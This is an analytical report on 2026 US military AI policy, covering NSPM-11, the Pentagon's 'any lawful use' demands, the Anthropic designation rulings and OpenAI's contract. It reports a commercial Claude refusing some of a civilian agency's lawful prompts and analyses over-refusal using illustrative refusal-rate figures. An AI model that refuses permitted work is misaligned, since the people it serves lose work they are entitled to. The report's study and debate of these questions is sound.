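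In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum-25, and the White House issued a framework for AI in national security alongside it. Unlike the directive, the framework covered intelligence agencies and software that is not a weapon. It banned agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Agencies could rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw it.

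A second group of uses counted as "high-impact", such as labelling someone a known or suspected terrorist mainly on the basis of an AI output. Agencies could proceed with these if they followed minimum practices, including a written risk assessment, realistic testing, monitoring, operator training and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risks to safety or privacy, unacceptably obstruct critical operations or do exceptionally grave damage to national security.

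Some of the bans only repeated existing law, but the rule on casualty estimates added a requirement to test decision-support software, which Directive 3000.09 largely does not cover.

NSPM-11 ended this arrangement. It rescinds Biden's October 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework, although NSPM-11 does not name it. Trump ordered a classified annex and a replacement policy, due within 90 days, that should follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. High-impact uses may therefore regain some safeguards, but the public will not see all of the new rules.

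The new memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to test it. They may not use it to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance clause adds little, since such surveillance was already illegal. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a US privacy group, dismisses the commitments to civil liberties as lip service. The testing requirements are more substantial. On paper, Trump kept the safety limits in general terms but dropped most of the specific ethical ones.

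### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Five months before NSPM-11, Hegseth told the Pentagon to move faster. His AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, is a six-page memorandum to senior leaders. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

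Alignment usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth did not define the term, give evidence for his comparison of the risks or say how much misbehaviour would be too much. He also applied the comparison to very different systems. One of the strategy's seven flagship projects gives staff access to commercial chatbots, and another develops AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The balance of risks can hardly be the same for both, because a chatbot that misreads an instruction about a travel form wastes a few minutes, while the same failure in a targeting system can kill people.

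Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements". His list of possible blockers includes testing and certification, data sharing, contracting, hiring and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. The board can waive many of the department's own rules but not acts of Congress. Read literally, its power extends even to the senior review in Directive 3000.09, but the strategy doesn't mention the directive, which reserves that waiver for the deputy secretary. The under secretary who runs the board is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, and so is responsible for both scrutinising such weapons and speeding them up.

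There is little public evidence of what the board has done, but a separate order shows the same approach in practice. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the order, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 and which sets out instructions for buying defences against drones. Lawyers should complete a weapons review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat another service's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the system. The order makes refusing a request more work than approving it, which will probably affect decisions even where the formal standard stays the same.

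The department wants to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth made this a "primary procurement criterion". In *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant writing for the Naval Postgraduate School's research programme, doubts that the services can do it. Courtney found that network approvals routinely take three to six months or longer. The Army also needs a separate approval for each setting, so a model cleared for its office network cannot automatically go to troops in the field. Courtney thinks the board will help only case by case, after a delay has occurred, and would prefer a standing route by which the services accept each other's approvals.

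**Objectivity benchmarks.** The chief digital and AI office had 90 days, until 9 April, to create benchmarks for "model objectivity". Hegseth wanted to exclude models that he believed could not give truthful answers because of "ideological tuning". The closest known result is procurement guidance from October 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes its two principles, which are that language models should put factual accuracy first and admit uncertainty, and that they should not slant their answers towards an ideology. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output may have broken these principles. This complaints procedure does not give buyers a score for comparing models before purchase. Contracting officers may also ask for a supplier's usage policy and safeguard details, so the department could learn more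 about the limits inside the models it buys.

Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Most of these contracts are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the language was added. The department did try to enforce the requirement, and its demand led to the dispute with the AI company Anthropic described in the next section.

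*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, warned suppliers that such clauses would conflict with common commercial safeguards and that they might need separate products for the military. NSPM-11 then went further by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system, degrade it or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also seek to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year, but must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. This procedure for keeping a supplier is stricter than the one for waiving the senior review of an autonomous weapon.

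At least one new rule sets limits rather than loosening them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports on an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. These requirements protect the department's own systems, and race theory predicts that buyers will keep limits of that kind.

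Congress has also imposed duties, which the board cannot waive. Courtney lists several from the defence act of December 2025, which required a policy on AI security and governance within 180 days and a team to assess AI models by June 2026. That team must write standards for performance, testing procedures and principles for ethical use. But the act leaves the content of those standards to the department, so lenient standards could satisfy it.

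### What "lawful" leaves out

A contract that permits any lawful use keeps only the existing safeguards that have the force of law. The table shows where four limits come from and who can remove them.

| Limit | Where it exists | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| No deliberate attacks on civilians | The law of war | No US official |
| A team to assess AI models | The 2025 defence act | Congress |
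| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The department |
| No use in surveillance, whatever the law permits | A supplier's usage policy | Already overridden by the clause |

The third row causes the most confusion. Suppose a company accepts the clause because Pentagon policy requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons. A year later, the deputy secretary waives the review for a new drone that runs on the company's model. If no statute or treaty forbids the drone, its use is lawful and the Pentagon has not breached the contract. The company has lost the safeguard it relied on, even though the contract is unchanged. It could have protected itself by copying the directive's current text into the contract, but the clause is meant to exclude that kind of restriction.

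Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a US advocacy group, raised a related objection to the same wording in a civilian draft, arguing that many government uses are clearly legal but conflict with public norms and suppliers' terms of service. Legislators write laws slowly and often before a technology exists. When a new capability makes some activity much cheaper, the law may permit it only because nobody expected it to be practical.

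Defenders of the clause can reply that this is how democratic government normally works: if the law permits something harmful, Congress should change the law. Bills to do so are before Congress. But Congress acts more slowly than the department can rewrite a directive, which weakens this reply.

### How civilian agencies buy AI

The White House budget office sets the rules for civilian purchases. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it. The memorandum on use kept minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, impact assessments and human oversight. It let chief AI officers waive these practices. The one on buying dealt mainly with competition, ownership of data and the danger of depending on one supplier. Neither covered national security systems. A third memorandum, in December 2025, required agencies to put the two principles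 on accuracy and neutrality into their contracts for language models, and to update their procedures by 11 March 2026.

The wording on lawful use reached civilian procurement in the same month. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, published a draft clause on 6 March. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*, a legal commentary, quotes another term, under which a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would have overridden commercial terms of service, and companies with standing federal contracts would have had 60 days to accept it or lose those contracts.

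This went beyond the January strategy in one respect, because the ban on refusals would have applied to the model's own behaviour, while a licence for any lawful purpose only stops a supplier from objecting to a use. A civilian agency might therefore have needed a version of a commercial chatbot with some of its safety training removed, even though it had no battlefield reason to want one. Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, linked the draft to the Pentagon's dispute and reported that the department was considering similar terms.

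Suppliers objected that the draft was too broad, including in its ban on AI components from foreign companies. GSA dropped the ban in a 17 June revision and issued the final clause on 28 September. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final version applies only where the government is specifically buying a system with a language model as a material feature, and the government either feeds its own data into the model or receives data from it. The clause replaces the earlier terms on unbiased AI with a single duty to make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity.

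The clause took effect on 19 October. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists its main subjects as supply chains, intellectual property, notices of incidents and model changes, and the return or deletion of data. It is unclear whether the licence for any lawful purpose survived. Even so, the retreat on other points shows that suppliers have some bargaining power when a rule affects thousands of ordinary contractors at once, though a single company negotiating over a classified contract has less.

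### The department's reasons and the objections to them

The best argument for the Pentagon's approach is that delay also kills people. If drones are attacking a base, a second safety review of a jammer that another service has already cleared may add very little safety and leave the troops exposed for weeks. Some of what Hegseth calls blockers is duplicated work. In Courtney's example, if the Air Force certified a model for monitoring aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy would test it from scratch and would not have to look at the Air Force's evidence.

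Using old software is also risky. Hegseth argued that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If he is right, a six-month safety approval process leaves analysts with a less accurate model in the meantime, which can cause the errors the process was meant to prevent.

The argument about suppliers is instead about who has the right to decide. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The White House does not want any company to be able to withdraw a system while soldiers are depending on it during a mission. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in remarks quoted by Mint that he needed a partner who would not "wig out in the middle". He was thinking of defence against Chinese hypersonic missiles and drone swarms, when there would be no time to negotiate. He also feared that a supplier's policy preferences might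 distort a model's answers when a contractor used the model to design weapons.

Rivalry with China is behind these changes. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the strategy as partly a response to China's rapid military build-up. The White House claims that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If so, American restraint would not protect anyone from Chinese systems and could help China win.

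Each of these arguments has a gap. The argument about suppliers shows that a company should not have the last word, but not that the limits themselves are wrong. The department could reject a supplier's ban on some use and then adopt the same ban as its own rule, or ask Congress to enact it. Hegseth instead ordered the AI office to bring all existing policy guidance into line with his strategy. This suggests that the department objects to some of the limits as well as to who set them.

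The argument about newer models relies on averages. A new release may do better on most tasks but worse on the one a particular unit needs, and only testing on that task will show this. Thirty days leaves little time for such a test, especially if testing is itself listed as a possible blocker. The directive requires new testing when a weapon's software changes, so frequent updates add testing work while the department is trying to shorten it.

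Rivalry with China only partly explains the timing of the 2026 changes. Hegseth wrote that the United States should "build on its lead", but race models predict that a country with a comfortable lead will keep more of its limits. He may regard the lead as fragile. However, Courtney traces American policy on military AI back to the response to China's national AI plan of 2017, and the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles three years after that plan, under the same president who later signed NSPM-11. By 2026, the rival and the president were the same, but the available technology had changed a great deal and different people ran the department.

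Using shared reviews to speed up approval also depends on a common standard of evidence, which the services lack. Courtney found that each service sets its own thresholds for sample sizes, statistical methods and tests against hostile interference, even for systems with comparable risks. If the services must accept each other's approvals before they agree on those thresholds, a supplier can take its model to whichever service requires the least evidence.

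## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, refused to accept the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term in full. It gave up most of its restrictions on military customers but kept two, and in March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Two federal courts have since ruled on that decision, one in Anthropic's favour and one in the Pentagon's. Much of the public record of the negotiations comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The order sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

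### The 2025 agreement and the demand to change it

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. It also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department.

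Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department had bought Claude on those terms without calling them a security risk.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions. Commercial Claude has filters that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, but Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. If an officer had used Claude Gov to compile files on American protesters, the company would not have known unless someone told it.

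In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial chatbots. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let it, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". This was some months before Hegseth's January memorandum extended the same demand to all AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except the two prohibitions. From December until early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

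### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said the department had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

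If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He would be treating the company as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential in the second.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth followed with an order to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

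The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The phase-out and the war with Iran

On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, and extended the ban to defence companies' Pentagon contracts. The department itself had the clearest exemption, because Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, although he wanted other contractors to stop dealing with the company immediately.

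The law behind one of the designations is also narrower than Hegseth's post. It applies to national security systems and excludes equipment a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract. A missile manufacturer whose accountants used Claude for payroll would have broken Hegseth's ban as he worded it, but probably not the law.

The war with Iran began within days of the breakdown in talks. The Pentagon still used Anthropic's models to support its operations there, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* adds that the military said humans made the final decisions. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that US forces had already used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan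 leader Nicolás Maduro.

These reports suggest that the department had come to depend heavily on a supplier it was trying to remove. They don't show that Anthropic's limits hindered the military, because planning or intelligence analysis would not have breached either of the company's exceptions.

It is unclear how far the removal went. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But government lawyers later argued before Judge Lin that the company's federal contracts were still in place. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or for its supply chain, which does not rule out other uses.

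### The Pentagon's arguments

Trump and Hegseth argued mainly that elected leaders, not companies, should decide what the armed forces may do. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on terms "that would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under missile attack could hardly wait for that call. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself. Granting exceptions would have made the limit more flexible, but it would also have involved the company in live military decisions, so Michael had some reason to dislike the idea.

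Amodei accepted part of the argument about authority. He wrote that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Michael pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned another contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

The department also worried that Anthropic might withdraw or alter Claude during an operation. Michael's memorandum warned that the company could disable the model if it felt its limits had been crossed. But Anthropic gave the court evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. Michael made the claim that Anthropic could disable the model in a declaration on 17 March, but dropped it from his next one, a week later. Anthropic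 could still refuse to supply the next model, but that would give the department time to find a replacement.

The government then relied on a third argument, that Anthropic could secretly build its own preferences into a future version of Claude. Anthropic replied that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Testers cannot try every input, however, and might miss a subtle bias. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The argument therefore supports testing every supplier's models thoroughly, or having the state train its own. The government's lawyers also said that the worry would remain whatever the contract said, so it is hard to see how accepting the government's terms by the deadline would have helped Anthropic.

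The main documented case of refusals comes from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 it was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. Michael could reasonably cite the case as evidence that a developer's choices affect what a government user gets. It is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had adapted for national security work.

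### Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including in unusual cases, and how they fail. For example, a model that identifies targets correctly 99% of the time would make about ten errors in 1,000 decisions. An officer checking each decision would catch some of those errors before anyone fired, but a fully autonomous weapon would act on all ten.

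A safety limit of this kind should lapse once the models are good enough. But Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so the Pentagon might have doubted that better test results would ever settle the matter.

It is also fair to ask who should judge reliability. Anthropic knows how it trained the model, while the department has test ranges, classified scenarios and combat experience. Directive 3000.09 also provides for a review by senior officials. If they apply that review strictly, they should reject an unreliable weapon anyway, and Anthropic's ban adds little. The ban matters most if they waive the review or approve a weapon too easily. Its drawback is that it covers a whole category of weapons, so it treats one that attacks warships on the open sea the same as one that picks out fighters in a crowded city.

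### How bought data can make mass surveillance lawful

Anthropic based its other exception on the claim that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Commercial location data is one example. Many phone apps record where their users go, and companies called data brokers buy and resell those records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's long-term location history from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether the government needs a warrant to buy similar records from data brokers. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office that it did not think a warrant was required.

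Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for 100,000 phones in an American city. The records contain no names, but an analyst can usually identify the owner of a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at another. At half an hour per phone, one analyst would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to identify all the owners and summarise their habits, so in practice the agency would look only at a few suspects.

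If a language model needs 30 seconds per phone, 100 copies running at once can finish in just over eight hours. The agency can then list everyone who attended a particular protest and regularly visits a mosque. It can do this without tapping a phone or searching a house and, on its reading of the law, without a warrant. The law restricted how the state collected data, while the cost of analysts restricted what it did with the data it could buy, and AI removes most of that cost.

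Executive rules restrict how intelligence agencies handle information about Americans, but a president can change them. The 2024 White House framework, which banned tracking people for exercising their rights, was still in effect during the negotiations. It had almost certainly ended by June, just over three months after Anthropic declined to rely on existing law alone.

The exception has practical weaknesses. It keeps only Claude out of such a programme, so the agency can use another company's model. "Mass surveillance" also needs a definition, because an analyst who traces 50 contacts of a suspected spy may handle a lot of data about innocent Americans too.

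Rivalry with foreign armies does little to explain the Pentagon's resistance to this limit, although counter-intelligence officers might disagree. A ban on autonomous weapons could weaken the military significantly, but the department opposed both exceptions. Hegseth gave another motive when he accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power".

### Whether a seller may limit military use

Sellers often restrict how customers use their products, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do so when it offered to help with the switch to another supplier. The Pentagon replies that national defence is different because a seller's refusal can leave soldiers without something they need.

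The strength of that reply depends on whether the department has alternatives. If other companies will provide a similar model without conditions, as Hegseth told Amodei, then a refusal delays the department only until it switches, and calling that a veto is misleading. If only one company has an essential capability, or if every leading developer adopts the same ban, then private terms do determine what the military can do. The government would then have a better case for compulsion, ideally under a law that Congress wrote for essential suppliers.

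Anthropic's later work shows that such a situation could arise. In April the company announced that it would deploy its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and it later gave government partners access. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and repair software vulnerabilities.

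In November Michael gave CNBC another reason for the designation. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, so the companies that build weapons could not use Claude for the work the department needed. These restrictions go beyond the two exceptions in the court record, perhaps because contractors using the commercial version face stricter terms. Even if he is right, that only makes Claude unsuitable for weapons work. The department can require a different product without accusing Anthropic of endangering national security.

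### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth used two statutes to designate Anthropic, and the company challenged their use in separate courts on 9 March. Lawfare noted that no court had interpreted either statute before and that no other domestic company was known to have received such a designation.

| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence purchases for national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
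| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage, maliciously alter, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Struck down | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

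On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco provisionally blocked the first designation and the Trump and Hegseth orders. In August she ruled that they violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had complained in a memorandum of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also ruled that the government had breached the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond.

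The designation also failed under the statute. Lin read section 3252 as covering covert acts such as sabotage, which have little in common with a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The law also requires the defence secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Lin found no sign that Hegseth had done so.

The department's own regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He did so one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. The company lost only a few points, including a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. MeriTalk stressed that Lin left the department free to choose another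 supplier by lawful means.

The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. In September the court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

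*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), which is critical of the ruling, explains the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" implies malicious intent, like the words before it in the statute, and that Hegseth had found no such intent. The majority held that the statute does not require malice. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited past cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those cases.

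The majority agreed that Anthropic's statements were protected speech but saw no causal link between them and the designation. In its view, Hegseth had reacted to the failure of the contract talks. The majority also excused the lack of advance notice on grounds of urgency, citing the war with Iran. Lawfare had described 30 days' notice as normal under the 2018 act.

The majority's reading of the statute is broad. Every AI developer trains its own models and can update them, so any developer could pose the same risk whether or not it sets limits on military use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the reasoning would also cover a logistics company that refused to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection. But judges know less than the defence secretary about what might go wrong in a war, which is a serious reason to let him act on a risk he can't prove.

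### What the courts settled

Both rulings can stand because they concern statutes with different wording. They conflict over motive. Lin concluded that the government punished speech, while the Washington majority concluded that it responded to a failed negotiation. The difference matters to other suppliers because Lin's view allows the department to end a contract but not to punish a company for arguing with it in public. The majority's view also allows the department to exclude the company from other contractors' Pentagon work if the company's refusal creates a risk that the 2018 act covers.

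Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision had been reported by the start of December, and the section 4713 designation remained in force. Contractors whose agreements include the relevant clauses may have to tell the government where they use Claude and stop using it for Pentagon work if ordered to.

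The financial damage is hard to measure. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, which Adevărul describes as a record. Lin had blocked the widest of the measures after less than a month, so the listing does not prove that they were mild. A smaller company without Anthropic's other customers might have given in before any court ruled.

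Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, or whether an agency may compile profiles of Americans from purchased data. Neither court decided which limits a military contract should contain. Even if Anthropic won every remaining appeal, the Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use" and give the work to a supplier that accepted it.

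## What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

The Pentagon quickly found willing suppliers. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted "all lawful use" in February 2026, OpenAI signed a deal a few days later, and Google followed in April. Their terms differ, and outsiders know them only from company statements, leaks and heavily redacted records.

### The 2025 agreements and their amendments

The Intercept, a US news site, obtained the records, more than 400 pages, through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the paperwork for four agreements, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced the agreements in July 2025. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, but the firm commitments were probably far smaller, since HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the potential value of OpenAI's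 agreement as $1,999,999.

The department asked for prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in work ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The companies would also comment on its AI strategy, join simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own next models, and the department could give them test data and briefings on missions and threats. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI.

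Developers see new models first, so the department had good reason to ask them about risks. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products, and that she would rather rely on independent assessors.

The American Bazaar (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI offered custom national security models only on "a limited basis" and said every use had to comply with its policies. Later amendments to the four agreements added new products and services, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

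One OpenAI amendment, dated 27 February 2026, covers classified networks and lets the company's engineers work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. Its "System Oversight" section is entirely redacted. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, which may contain one.

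### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Another OpenAI document, labelled P00003, expands the 2025 agreement. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, it includes a plan to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that are "designed for national security use cases" and "have minimal refusal rates". The definition gives no figure for the refusal rate and does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

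OpenAI and the department both deny that they agreed to this wording. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the document was an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the final contract omits it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

Several facts cast doubt on these denials. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version, P00003, that day. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the phrase was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised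 to provide the correct one, but gave no date.

The lawyer may have made a mistake, since a government office can easily file a draft under the same number as the final text. The Pentagon's denial is also narrower than OpenAI's, because a clause signed on 6 February and replaced on 27 February would no longer be in an "active" contract. The 27 February version keeps the heading about Mission Models, but the text beneath it is redacted. Publishing the signed P00003 would settle the matter. However, OpenAI itself says the department asked for the wording.

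### How to measure a limit by its refusals

Refusal rates are easier to compare than most limits on AI, because a tester can send the same requests to two versions of a model and count how many each declines. A buyer can also write the rate into a contract as an acceptance test. But a single rate counts refusals the buyer should want together with those it shouldn't.

Suppose the Pentagon tests a model on 1,000 lawful requests and 100 unlawful ones. The model gives each request a risk score and refuses those above a threshold. Some lawful requests look alarming, such as a question about a bomb's blast radius, and some unlawful ones look routine, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. The figures below are invented.

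| Version of the model | Lawful requests refused | Unlawful requests refused | Unlawful requests answered | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious threshold | 100 | 90 | 10 | 17.3% |
| Looser threshold | 20 | 60 | 40 | 7.3% |
| Minimal refusals | 2 | 15 | 85 | 1.5% |
| Retrained to tell the groups apart | 20 | 90 | 10 | 10.0% |

Moving from the cautious threshold to the looser one prevents 80 wrong refusals, but the model then answers 30 more unlawful requests. Retraining prevents the same 80 wrong refusals without increasing the number of unlawful requests the model answers. A buyer who looks only at the overall rate would still prefer the looser threshold, because 7.3% is lower than 10.0%.

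A model that refused every unlawful request and no lawful ones would still refuse 100 of the 1,100 requests, or 9.1%. If a contract capped the refusal rate at 5%, the model could refuse only 55 requests and would have to answer at least 45 unlawful ones. A better clause would set a maximum refusal rate for lawful requests and a minimum for unlawful ones.

The Pentagon's complaint about refusals still has merit, because unlawful requests are probably rare in daily work. If only 10 requests in 10,000 are unlawful, the cautious model refuses 999 lawful requests and 9 unlawful ones, so about 99% of its refusals are mistakes. Staff would reasonably conclude that the model hinders their work.

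In a military test, the department's own lawyers would normally decide which test requests are lawful. A refusal rate also doesn't reflect uses that look harmless one request at a time. An agency could send a model 100,000 requests, each to summarise one phone's movements, and might never trigger a refusal.

### OpenAI's deal of February and March 2026

OpenAI signed its classified agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Hours earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic's stand (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI then published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's".

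OpenAI's contract allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI also lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The table compares OpenAI's published terms with Anthropic's position in the dispute.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
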